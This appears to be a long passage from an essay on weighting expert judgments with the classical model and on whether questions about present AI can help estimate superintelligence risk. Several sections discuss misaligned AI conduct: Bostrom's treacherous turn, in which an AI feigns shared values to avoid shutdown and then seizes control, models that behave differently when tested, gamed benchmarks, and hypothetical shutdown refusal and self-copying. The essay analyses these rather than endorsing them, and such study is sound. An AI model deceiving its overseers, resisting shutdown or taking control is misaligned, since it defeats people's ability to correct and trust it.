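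At least one of Cooke's corrections went against his own method. In 2011, Flandoli and colleagues tested the classical model on five datasets and generally found that performance weights were better calibrated than equal weights. Cooke reports that their code chose the cut-off incorrectly. For a panel on Vesuvius, they had scored performance weights at 0.377 and equal weights at 0.365. The corrected scores were 0.231 and 0.380, so equal weights did clearly better.

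In the largest test, published in 2014, Justin Eggstaff, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani tried every possible way of splitting the seed questions in 62 studies into training and test sets. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 45 of the studies. The performance-weighted medians were also closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions, but those predictions reuse the same seed questions repeatedly, so they amount to far fewer than 75 million independent tests.

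In their results, however, the lead of performance weights shrank as more questions went into setting the weights and fewer into testing them, and in relative terms it declined when the sets used for weighting were very large. One would expect the opposite if more data produced better weights. Colson and Cooke reply that very few studies had that many seed questions, so the decline may be noise. In their own 33 studies, the relative lead grew with the share of questions used for weighting. They also combined their results with the 40 of the 62 studies that did not overlap with theirs or come from splitting a larger study. Performance weights did better in 54 of these 73 studies, which would happen by chance about once in 40,000 times.

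Colson and Cooke used Eggstaff's code after correcting some errors found after he published. They describe it as the only cross-validation code checked against Excalibur. Mazzuchi has since written papers with Cooke, and practitioners of the classical model produced nearly all the data. So the evidence comes largely from one group, though they have published the data for others to test.

### Are the weights stable?

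A win on average is weak evidence that any particular set of weights is reliable. In 2018, Cooke took part in a study of how melting ice sheets will affect sea levels, with 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Across the 560 ways to leave out three of the questions, eight experts got some weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero, which gave the expert no influence, to one, which let that expert alone decide the answer.

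Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the weighting method but not a specific combination of experts. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it reassures a client less, because the client has only one panel and one set of weights. An expert who lost all influence because of three questions would have good reason to complain.

The instability raises the possibility that the experts do not really differ and the weights reflect noise. K. J. Wilson, who studied the older Delft data in 2017, was concerned that performance may not be a lasting property of an expert. Someone may have been tired, or unlucky in the choice of questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi call this possibility the *random expert hypothesis*. To test it, they randomly redistribute the experts' answers to each seed question among the panel members, repeating the process 1,000 times for each study.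 After a shuffle, "expert 1" has one panel member's answer to the first question, another's answer to the second, and so on.

If the differences between experts were only noise, the real panel should look like the shuffled ones. If one expert is good and nine are badly overconfident, shuffling leaves everybody with mostly bad answers, and the good score disappears. The researchers therefore compared each real panel's average calibration score with the averages of its shuffled versions. The real average was above the shuffled median in 42 of 49 studies, compared with about 24 or 25 expected by chance. It was above the 95th percentile in 20 studies, compared with two or three expected by chance. They estimate that the differences between experts might be only noise in about a fifth of the panels.

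This is strong evidence that most panels contain real differences in skill, but it does not show that performance weights are better than equal weights. Cooke and colleagues argue that it does, because they think equal weights could be at least as good only if the random expert hypothesis were true. But experts can differ in skill while equal weights do just as well, either because ten questions are too few to identify the skilled ones or because the errors of different experts partly cancel out. The cross-validation results are the relevant evidence on which weights do better, and equal weights won in seven of the 49 studies.

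Shuffling also detects only noise that affects one answer at a time. If an expert was tired for the whole session, or if the seed questions happened to suit her speciality, all her answers would be affected together, and this would appear in the test as a real difference between her and her colleagues. So would an error that affects many of her answers because the questions share a cause.

### Held-out questions are still seed questions

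Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that if experts' performance depends on something specific to the seed questions, the cross-validation results "might not extend to the variables of interest". In each test, the held-out questions came from the same list as the questions that set the weights. The same analysts wrote both sets, usually for the same session, and chose them because their answers would become known. Cross-validation can therefore show whether skill on some seed questions predicts skill on others in the same study, but not whether that skill extends to the target questions. Analysts later observed the answers to target questions in only two of the 45 older studies and in none of the 33 newer ones.

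The Great Lakes study shows how large the gap between held-out and target questions can be. Every held-out question was about 2006, while many of the target questions were about how the lakes would have developed if ocean-going ships had never reached them. An expert who reads the annual reports closely might estimate fish catches very well and still have no special insight into what the lakes would have been like without the invaders. Cross-validation would not reveal this, because none of the held-out questions was about a hypothetical past.

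The classical model's record suggests that testing experts usually identifies real differences in how well they judge their own uncertainty, and that weighting them accordingly usually gives narrower ranges on similar questions, with a small loss of calibration. A panel on superintelligence with ten seed questions about present AI could pass the same cross-validation test. That would show the regulator that experts who did well on eight of those questions tend to do well on the other two, but not whether they judge the safety of superintelligence well.

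## When accuracy on test questions carries over

Performance weighting depends on transfer, meaning that experts who are more accurate on the seed questions also tend to be more accurate on the target question. Cross-validation can't check this. The correlation doesn't have to be perfect, but if it is zero, the weights are effectively random and the combined answer will usually be worse than a simple average.

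### What it costs to trust the wrong expert

Suppose ten experts estimate the same quantity, and each is off by an independent random amount with the same variance, σ². If expert i gets weight wᵢ and the weights add up to 1, the error of the combined estimate has this variance:

σ² × (w₁² + w₂² + … + w₁₀²)

With equal weights, every wᵢ is 0.1 and the squares sum to 0.1, so averaging cuts the variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third. If the top scorer on the seed questions gets all the weight, the sum is 1 and the variance stays at σ². If seed scores are unrelated to accuracy on the target question, the regulator then throws away nine useful answers for no benefit. In practice, the classical model often gives a single expert all the weight.

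If the score carries some information, the benefit of using it depends on how much better the best expert is and how reliably she gets the top score. Suppose one of the ten has a typical error only a tenth as large as the others'. Her answer alone would have a variance of 0.01σ², compared with 0.09σ² for the average of all ten. If she gets the top score with probability q, the expected squared error from trusting only the top scorer is σ² × (0.01q + 1 − q), which beats the average only if q is above 92%. Giving the top scorer half the weight and sharing the rest equally among the others is safer, but beating the average still requires q to be above about 76%.

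These figures overstate the benefit of averaging, because real experts read the same papers and often make the same mistakes. If half of each expert's error variance comes from something all ten share, such as a flawed dataset, averaging leaves 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the variance, and adding experts can't bring it below 0.5. Using only the top scorer's answer leaves all of that expert's error variance. Seed questions can help with a shared error only if at least one expert doesn't make it and the answers reveal which one.

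The example also concerns single best guesses, where averaging works best. Pooling ten wide distributions with equal weights still gives a wide one, so a client who wants narrower ranges has more to gain from weighting experts by their test scores, if those scores carry over to the real question.

### From one subject to another

The classical model requires seed questions from the experts' own subject, mainly because performance on general-knowledge questions did not predict performance in the field when Cooke, Mendel and Thijs tested this in 1988. They compared experienced and inexperienced experts on almanac questions and on questions from their own field. The two groups did about equally well on the almanac questions, but the experienced group did much better on the field questions. General-knowledge questions are the easiest to write, since any almanac has thousands of answers, and they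 would work as seed questions if the ability to judge one's own uncertainty carried over from one subject to another.

Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2022), in *What is a Good Calibration Question?*, set performance weights using seed questions, many of them from outside the subject of interest, then checked the weighted forecasts on held-out questions. Performance weights beat equal weights on the combined score but not on calibration. Whether the weights came from relevant or irrelevant questions made no appreciable difference.

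The study gives little support to the conclusion that relevance doesn't matter. The experts could not adapt their knowledge across very different subjects, and a good result on the questions that set the weights did not accurately predict performance on unrelated questions. If calibration did not improve, the gain in the combined score must have come from narrower ranges. The information score hardly depends on the true answers, and an expert who habitually gives narrow ranges will probably do so on any subject, even if her knowledge doesn't carry over. Hemming and colleagues advise analysts who can't find relevant seed questions to use equal weights and to improve the judgments in other ways.

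The advice assumes that an analyst can recognise a relevant question, and there are some conventional rules for choosing one. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) says that seed questions should call on the knowledge needed for the target questions and should be neither easy to guess nor so hard that an expert could not reasonably form a judgment. It also recommends that at least two people who know the subject review the list. The answers usually come from official data that nobody has published yet, according to *Questions of interest and calibration questions*, a page from a TU Delft course on the method. Calleo notes that analysts usually take seed questions from the same measurement campaign as the targets, which keeps them relevant but makes their answers likely to share a cause.

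None of these rules sets a limit on how far a seed question can be from the target before it stops being useful. Hemming and her co-authors raised this as an open problem in 2020, and pointed out that choosing relevant questions is subjective because the boundaries of a subject are often unclear. Two reviewers can confirm that a question about fish catches belongs to fisheries science, but a computer scientist and a political scientist might well disagree about which subject the safety of superintelligence belongs to.

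### From the near future to the distant future

The 2020 paper also shows how hard it is to find good questions about even the near future. In it, 58 people answered 13 questions about what future monitoring of the Great Barrier Reef would find, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey of a particular reef would record. The researchers had trouble thinking of questions that could be answered within three to six months, even though the reef is heavily monitored.

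Once the survey results came in, the researchers could score all 58 participants against them. Only 23 had a calibration score above 0.05. The participants had worked in eight groups, and the researchers computed several kinds of weights for each group. With the cut-off chosen to give the best result, the typical group's combined score was 0.50 or 0.60, depending on the version, compared with 0.41 for equal weights. The typical calibration score was 0.36 either way, so the gain again came from narrower ranges. In some groups, the best guesses from these weights were less accurate than those of the median participant.

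The answers to the 13 questions in Hemming and colleagues' study became known, but the study doesn't test whether accuracy carries over to other questions, because it used the same 13 to set the weights and to measure the result. Hemming and colleagues say they did not address performance on other questions. A proper test would have used half of the questions to set the weights and scored the rest, ideally years later.

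Old long-range forecasts are hard to use as a substitute. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a study by Luke Muehlhauser for the funder Open Philanthropy, examined past forecasts that reached at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, the information needed to check others was hard to find, and forecasters rarely gave numbers for their confidence. Open Philanthropy adds that a government agency may have stopped reliably measuring a variable by the time the forecast comes due. A 20-year question about AI written today carries the same risk, since few current benchmarks are likely to be in use by then.

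Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking precise questions decades ago and keeping the answers. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analyses probabilities that people gave in 1988 and 1997 for changes within 5, 10 and 25 years, so the last period ended in 2022. The researchers chose questions about things that seldom change, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders run, to give long-range forecasting a reasonable chance of success.

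Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes in borders. On subjects where specialists had no short-range advantage, accuracy also fell faster as the forecast range grew. This is some of the best available evidence that short-range accuracy is informative about long-range accuracy. However, it compares groups of people and kinds of subject, so it does not show that the individual specialists who did best over five years also did best over 25. Weighting experts by past accuracy would require evidence of that.

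A plausible reason for the difference is that a nuclear weapons programme takes years and leaves traces that a specialist can follow, whereas borders often move when a state collapses suddenly, as the Soviet Union did three years after the first round of forecasts. Experts on AI disagree about which of these a loss of control would resemble. If it came after a long series of visible failures, specialists ought to have an advantage. If it came suddenly, the borders result suggests they might have none.

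### Forecasts of new technology

Superintelligence would be a new technology, and experts' record of forecasting new technology is not encouraging. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that, according to retrospective reviews, many expert forecasts of cost and performance have been inaccurate and seriously overconfident, with the true values too often outside the stated ranges.

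*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares expert forecasts with two simple rules. Under Wright's law, the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles. If that percentage is 20%, three doublings cut the cost to about half. Under a version of Moore's law, the cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. For six energy technologies, the paper checks forecasts dating from various past years against actual costs in 2019.

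The simple rules' ranges captured the actual costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer. But all the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues attribute this to structural change across the energy sector, driven by policies and by social and market forces. The experts' ranges for 2030 costs were also generally narrower than those from the rules.

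The common underestimate is a real case of the shared error in the ten-expert example. Suppose an analyst had tested an energy panel with seed questions about costs from before the change. Experts who understood the old pattern would have scored well, but they would have had no particular reason to expect a new one. Equal weights would not have fixed the problem either if nearly everyone on the panel was too pessimistic about costs.

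The study compared panels with formulas, so it does not show whether the better-calibrated panel members were closer to the truth than the others. The researchers also caution, in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, that they looked at one period and at technologies whose costs are correlated. If one policy change made several technologies cheaper at once, the six underestimates may be closer to one or two independent mistakes.

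### Ice sheets

Sea-level research is probably the best precedent for using performance weights on questions about the distant future. Jonathan Bamber, a glaciologist, and Willy Aspinall asked a panel of specialists how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100, and combined the answers with the classical model. Their 2013 paper reported a pooled median of 29 cm and a 95% quantile of 84 cm. In 2018 they worked with Cooke and others on the larger study whose weights proved unstable when the analysts left out a few seed questions. Some of its target questions extended to 2300.

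No expert forecasting ice loss for 2300 will live to learn the answer, so the case for the weights depends on the seed questions. Glaciology has plenty of these because satellites have tracked the height, speed and mass of the ice sheets for decades. An analyst can ask, for example, how much ice Greenland lost in a particular year before the experts have seen the figure. That loss depends on snowfall, melting and the flow of glaciers into the sea, as does the loss by 2100.

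An expert who scores well on questions about last year's ice-sheet melting may still forecast the next century badly. The worst outcomes depend on whether parts of West Antarctica would retreat rapidly once the ocean had undermined them, and nobody has watched that happen to a whole ice sheet. When Bamber and Aspinall asked whether the recent losses were a long-term trend or natural variability, the experts were undecided. An expert who believed in variability and one who believed in a trend could have given the same ranges for a single year and very different ones for 2100, so seed questions about single years could not have distinguished them.

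The method for combining the answers also mattered. Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal reanalysed the 2013 data with a method that accounted for the experts' disagreement, and got a high-end estimate of 53 cm instead of 84 cm. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke published a reply in 2016. The 31 cm difference would matter to someone deciding the height of a sea wall, and no measurement available now can show which estimate is better.

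### Nuclear waste repositories

The targets are even further away for nuclear waste. American rules required the operators of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in a New Mexico salt bed, to show that it would contain waste for 10,000 years. At Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the government planned a repository but later stopped funding it, one concern was that a volcano might break through the waste.

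In the mid-1990s, ten earth scientists estimated the probability that volcanic activity would disrupt the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain. Their combined estimate was about 1.5 in 100 million per year, with a 90% range from roughly 0.05 to 5 in 100 million. Regulators allowed analysts to ignore any event with less than one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years, or 1 in 100 million per year. Because the estimate was just above this threshold, the analysts had to include volcanoes in the safety assessment. Different weights on the experts could have put the estimate below the threshold.

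The organisers did not score the ten scientists on seed questions, and gave them all equal weight. Geologists find buried lava near the site by its magnetism, so the organisers could perhaps have written seed questions that asked for the age of a sample before a laboratory dated it. These would have tested knowledge of the region's volcanic history, which the target estimate also depended on. The scientists had a long record to work from, including a volcanic cone about 80,000 years old some 20 km from the site.

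The New Mexico repository raised a different kind of question, because the most likely way for waste to escape was for people in the distant future to drill into the repository while looking for oil, gas or minerals. Around 1990, Sandia National Laboratories asked four teams of experts to imagine future societies and estimate the probability of such drilling. Geologists have plenty of evidence about how the salt will behave over the next 10,000 years, because it has been stable for 250 million. But there is no such evidence about what people will want, know or remember in the year 8000, and it is hard to think of a seed question that would have distinguished good judges of this from bad ones.

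The Environmental Protection Agency eventually avoided having to decide whose picture of the future was best. Its rule required the operators to assume that drilling in the region would continue at the average rate of the previous 100 years. The assumption is a convention that everyone can inspect, and the safety assessment could use it without anyone having to believe that it was an accurate forecast.

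### What these cases had that superintelligence lacks

The most important advantage was known physics. Ice in 2100 will still flow downhill and melt at the same temperature, and radioactive elements will decay at the rates that laboratories measure today. A seed question about the present therefore tests knowledge that will still apply at the target date. Researchers have found regularities in how AI systems improve as developers use more computing power and data, but these describe average performance. No comparable law predicts what goals a system will have or whether it will accept correction when it becomes much more capable.

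The panels also had past analogues. During the last warm period, around 125,000 years ago, sea level was several metres higher than today, which gives glaciologists a rough check on how much ice a warmer world can lose. At Oklo in Gabon, natural nuclear reactions took place in a uranium deposit about two billion years ago, and geologists can measure how far the reaction products have moved since. For superintelligence, people sometimes cite the way humans came to dominate other animals, but that happened only once, and the other animals had not designed humans and could not test them. Experts also disagree about what it implies, so it can't be used to settle which of them is right.

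Finally, researchers had watched the same system, or part of it, at a smaller scale. When the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica collapsed in 2002, the glaciers behind it sped up, which showed what the loss of a larger shelf might do. At Yucca Mountain, engineers heated a section of rock for about four years to see how it would respond to the heat from nuclear waste. Present AI would be the equivalent for superintelligence if a superintelligent system turned out to be a larger version of it. Experts who expect that and experts who expect new behaviour at higher levels of ability might do equally well on questions about this year's systems, just as the glaciologists who disagreed about trends could have agreed about a single year.

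A rock or a glacier behaves the same way whether or not anybody is measuring it, but an AI system that could tell a test from real use might not. Accurate knowledge of its behaviour in tests would then be a poor guide to its behaviour outside them. If seed questions about present AI proved irrelevant for this or any other reason, the regulator could fall back on weighting the experts equally, as Hemming and her co-authors recommend, but would still be left with any error that the whole panel shares.

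## Questions about present AI as stand-ins for superintelligence

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, considered whether the classical model could help estimate the risk of human extinction. They judged it poorly suited because such an event has no precedent. As a possible workaround, they mentioned scoring experts on short-term AI milestones, in the hope that the scores reflect how well they judge the long term. But they saw "no obvious means" of finding out how the two kinds of success are related.

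Besides milestones, an analyst writing seed questions for a panel on superintelligence could ask about AI incidents, the unpublished results of safety experiments, tests in which a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one, or the history of other technologies. The table rates each of these on the usual requirements for seed questions and on relevance to safety.

| Candidate | Answer knowable? | Unknown to the experts? | Plentiful? | Relevant to safety? |
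|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores and other capability forecasts | Yes, within months | Yes | Very | Weakly |
| AI incidents | Partly, because reports are incomplete | Yes, for future incidents | Fairly | Moderately |
| Unpublished safety experiments on current models | Yes | Yes, except to the laboratory's staff | Only if laboratories cooperate | Strongly, if behaviour in tests carries over |
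| Weaker systems supervising stronger ones | Yes | Yes, if researchers run the tests for the panel | Fairly | Strongly, but for only part of the problem |
| Past technologies | Usually | Often not | Very | Weakly, through a disputed analogy |

### What each candidate would test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare AI systems. Questions such as "what will the highest score on this benchmark be at the end of March?" are easy to write, and the answers are known soon afterwards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 specialists in fields such as AI safety, cybersecurity and risk analysis. It describes benchmarks as most useful for showing whether a capability exists, and as a poor measure of how likely or how harmful its use would be. Workshop participants also worried about gamed scores, systems that can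 tell when they are being tested, and benchmarks on which the best systems already score near the maximum.

The way a question defines its terms can make it even less relevant. In 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on the platform Metaculus gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, agreed with the figure but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defines parity by performance on graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science. A correct forecast on this question would therefore show only that a panel member can predict how AI performs on exams.

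Incidents are closer to what a regulator worries about. An analyst might ask how often a public database will record an AI system acting against its operators' instructions next year. The number would be easy to look up but hard to interpret. According to Jackson and colleagues, participants suspected that developers highlight successes and leave out failures. Records also tend to lack detail about what the AI system did, and its contribution is difficult to separate from that of the people using it. An expert who understands how companies report incidents could score well without knowing much about why the systems misbehave.

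Near misses might be more useful than completed disasters because there are more of them. Beard and colleagues describe a suggestion by Gordon Woo, a specialist in catastrophe risk, that analysts should count near misses when estimating the probability of rare events. If an asteroid of a certain size hits the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year, there is about a two in three chance that a century of records contains no hit. But the records may include several asteroids that passed close by, and astronomers can work out how many such passes to expect for each hit. For AI, a near miss might be a system that tried to copy itself to another computer before its operators stopped it. How close that came to a catastrophe depends on what the system would have done next, and experts disagree about that.

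Unpublished safety experiments probably come closest to what the classical model needs. Suppose a laboratory tells its current model to shut down in the middle of each of 5,000 different tasks and records the share of refusals. The experts then give their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for that share. This share is continuous, nobody outside the laboratory knows it, and researchers can produce as many such quantities as they have time for.

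The practical obstacles are manageable. Laboratory staff are among the best-informed experts but may have seen the results, so they would need questions about another laboratory's experiments. A laboratory could also influence which experts did well by choosing which results to hand over, so an independent body should set the list of experiments before anyone runs them. A system that recognises that it is in an experiment and behaves differently would be harder to deal with.

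One worry about superintelligence is that people would have to oversee something more capable than themselves. Researchers can imitate this with two present systems. Suppose a small model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly, and a large model trained on the correct answers reaches 90%. The researchers then train a fresh copy of the large model on the small model's answers, mistakes included. If this copy scores 78%, it has recovered 18 of the 30 points in the gap, or 60%. A seed question could be to predict the percentage of the gap recovered before anyone has run the test.

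The researchers can calculate it only because they know the correct answers, and nobody would have an answer key for a superintelligent system's best work. The large model in such a test also has no particular reason to mislead its supervisor, though a superintelligent system might have one.

An analyst could test experts on facts about past technologies, such as the accident rate in the first decade of commercial jets, but the answers are already in books. The analyst would have to pick obscure facts, and the test would then resemble the general-knowledge quiz that failed to predict performance in the experts' own field. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of the historical comparisons people have tried for AI, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, is informative about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of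 it.

A shared historical record also doesn't guarantee similar estimates. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the risk that research on modified influenza viruses starts a pandemic. Both came from the same simple model, in which a laboratory worker becomes infected and the infection then escapes, but they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

### Theories that expect the same behaviour

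Suppose a panel member correctly predicts that the laboratory's model will refuse to shut down in 1% of trials. She may think the model usually obeys because its developers have trained it well, and that they could do the same with a far more capable one. Or she may think it usually obeys because it is too weak to gain anything by refusing, and that a superintelligent successor would refuse. She would predict 1% in either case, so the regulator can't use her score to judge whether she is right about the successor.

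The philosopher Nick Bostrom has developed the pessimistic possibility into a theory he calls the treacherous turn. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, compare it with the views of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In Bostrom's account, a weak AI acts as people want because it can only do simple tasks, so any difference in values doesn't matter yet. At an intermediate level, it realises that its values differ from people's and that they would reprogram it or shut it down if they noticed, so it pretends to share theirs. Once it is too strong for them to stop, it takes control. Goertzel thinks the middle stage is unlikely because an intermediate AI would find it too hard to keep up "a web of lies". He thinks it would do something objectionable before it had learned to hide its intentions, and people would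 correct it. Baum and colleagues call this the sordid stumble.

Someone who believes in the treacherous turn and someone who believes that training has given the model good values both expect good behaviour from present systems. Bayes' rule puts a number on what the regulator can learn from seeing it. The *likelihood ratio* of an answer is its probability under one theory divided by its probability under the other, and if the questions are independent, the odds between the theories change like this:

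odds after 20 answers = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × … × r₂₀

where r₁ to r₂₀ are the likelihood ratios. If all of them are 1, the odds don't move. It makes no difference how many questions there are or how accurately the experts answer them. If each ratio is 1.1, the odds move by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, which would take a regulator from 50% confidence in one theory to 87%.

The factor of 6.7 overstates how much 20 slightly informative questions usually shift the odds, because it assumes that all 20 answers favour the same theory. Suppose one theory gives each event a 55% chance and the other gives it 50%. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in favour of the 55% theory by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, and each one that doesn't multiplies them by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. If the 55% theory is right, about 11 of the 20 events will happen and nine will not, so the odds will rise by a factor of only about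 1.1. It would typically take about 380 such questions to raise them by a factor of 6.7.

The formula for performance weights has no term for how relevant the seed questions are to the target question. In the invented example of experts A and B, ten seed questions gave A about 22 times B's weight. The same 22-to-1 weighting would have applied to the target question even if the seed questions had been about present AI and their answers had been about equally likely under competing theories of superintelligence.

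The sordid stumble is a partial answer to this, since Goertzel and Bostrom expect different things from systems of intermediate ability. If researchers repeatedly caught these systems in clumsy deceptions, that would support Goertzel's account. But after each discovery the developers would presumably retrain the system until it behaved well, and someone who believes in the treacherous turn would then suspect that training had taught it to hide its deceptions better.

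The rough figures that Baum and colleagues attached to the dispute also suggest that settling the disagreement about deception would not achieve much. They put the chance of failing to contain a dangerous AI at 0.6 on Bostrom's view and 0.5 on Goertzel's, the chance that people fail to give it safe goals at 0.9 and 0.4, and the chance that it doesn't arrive at safe goals by itself at 0.95 and 0.5. Multiplying these makes a catastrophe 51% likely on Bostrom's view and 10% likely on Goertzel's. The disagreement about deception contributes a factor of only 1.2 to this fivefold difference. Experiments on current models might also provide some evidence about how hard it is to instil good values. But the estimates of whether an AI would arrive at safe goals by itself depend partly on Goertzel's proposal that nearly all superintelligent minds would converge on the same values, which can't be tested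 on any present system.

Baum and colleagues stress that their numbers are mainly for illustration. They weighted the two men's arguments by their own judgment. On deception, they gave Goertzel 90% of the weight, partly because the AI of 2017 could recognise faces but was far from able to outwit humans by lying. The combined risk was about 25%, compared with 26% under equal weights.

### Rare disasters and short records

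Even a perfectly relevant question is not much use when a disagreement is mainly about the size of a small risk. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose members include Philip Tetlock, ran a tournament on threats to human survival. The median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Suppose a regulator finds the two numbers equally plausible and wants evidence favouring one of them by 20 to 1. A single question could not provide it, even if its answer always matched whether AI would cause extinction. A yes would favour the experts' number by about 8 to 1, and a no would favour the superforecasters' number by about 1.03 to 1.

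The probability that a trial passes without a disaster is 0.9962 if the risk is 0.38% and 0.97 if it is 3%. Each disaster-free trial therefore favours the lower estimate by a likelihood ratio of about 1.027, and it would take 113 in a row to reach a ratio of 20. Because the forecast covers the whole period to 2100, each comparable trial would be another world with its own century of AI development. Even if 0.38% were right, there would be a 35% chance of at least one disaster in those 113 trials, and a single disaster would shift the odds about eightfold towards the higher estimate.

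Narayanan and Kapoor extend the problem to judging the people who estimate risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. Forecaster F always reports it. Forecaster G does too, except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, so he overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that an observer would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts for a 95% chance that F outscores G under the logarithmic rule, and on the order of a trillion under the quadratic rule. The logarithmic rule scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened.

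These figures assume that F and G forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, so most of the difference between their scores is luck on everyday questions. If both answered the same questions, that luck would cancel out, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. An overestimate of rare events is therefore slightly easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, but a thousand independent questions about rare events is still about a hundred times as many as a typical panel answers.

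The logarithmic rule severely punishes forecasters who give too low a probability to something that happens, and the penalty is infinite if they gave it zero. But it needs a long record to catch experts who underestimate small risks. If an expert gives 0.1% to each of ten independent events whose real probability is 1%, there is about a 90% chance that none of them happens, and she then scores slightly better than a colleague who said 1%. For a regulator deciding whether experts are right to call superintelligence safe, underestimating a risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, and ten seed questions would usually miss that mistake.

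### Whether the probabilities have any basis

The track-record problem is the last step in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. They argue that a forecaster can justify a number to a sceptic in only three ways. She can point to past cases, as car insurers do with accident records, derive the number from a model of how the world works, or offer her own judgment and ask people to trust her record.

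Extinction by AI has no set of similar past cases and no reliable model. Asteroid strikes do have a reliable model, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Forecasts of extinction by AI therefore rest on personal judgment, and a good record on other subjects doesn't help if those subjects are too different. For example, nobody would start to expect an alien landing because a forecaster with an excellent record on elections predicted one. Critics who make this argument don't object to forecasting in general, and they accept that skill at predicting AI milestones is evidence of future skill at predicting AI milestones.

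One of several replies to the argument was *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates. Its host called the argument a misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology, the view that a probability expresses a degree of belief and so can apply to an event that happens only once. But Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly accept such probabilities in principle. They object that P(doom) estimates are too poorly supported to justify a costly policy to people who disagree with it.

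Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, written while she worked for Metaculus, points out that people who refuse to put a number on a risk still rely on one. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and she asks by how much. A reader commenting on their essay similarly argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a political position, and the signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* would put the burden on the developers instead.

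Hickman also replies that it is useful to track who is consistently wrong about AI in the short run, because someone who is repeatedly surprised by progress may not deserve trust when they call AI "all hype". This is a persuasive reason to give less weight to experts who expect safety because they think AI will never become very powerful. It is a much weaker reason to discount an expert who predicts rapid progress and expects it to go well.

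### Where the theories disagree about the next few years

The case for using seed questions about present AI is strongest when people who disagree about the ultimate risk also disagree about the near future. In Hickman's example, one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. Another puts the risk at 10% and the chance of the attack at 80%. If the attack happens, the likelihood ratio is 80 to 1 in favour of the second person's picture of the near future. If the deadline passes without an attack, it is about 5 to 1 in favour of the first person's. A handful of independent questions like this would quickly separate the two.

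She also has the first person raise his estimate to one in a thousand after an attack. Those numbers can't all be right, because his estimate today has to equal the average of his estimates after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely he thinks each outcome is. With a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand, he should already be at one in 100,000 or higher. The slip doesn't affect her argument, but the rule matters for choosing questions because it limits how much anyone can expect in advance to learn from one. A forecaster who puts the risk at 1%, and would raise it to 4% after an event she thinks is 10% likely, must lower it to about 0.67% if the event doesn't happen.

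In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this kind of reasoning to look systematically for informative questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three skilled generalist forecasters, and asked each for events that were at least 10% likely and would significantly change their estimate of the risk that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They used the interviews to write 75 questions with checkable answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their risk estimates if it did or didn't happen.

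The researchers ranked the questions by *value of information*, which is how much a forecaster expects to revise a forecast after learning the answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. A question about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen therefore scores very low. The researchers compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that would be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, a difference that chance would produce about one time in 40.

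Even with the ninefold advantage, the scores were low. The most informative question for 2030 scored 3.55% of the maximum possible. It concerned whether AI systems would deprive large numbers of people in some country of basic rights, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or keeping at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election. A question about income from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, scored 1.68%. The platform questions scored far lower. One on human-machine intelligence parity scored 0.14%, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about how such questions define parity.

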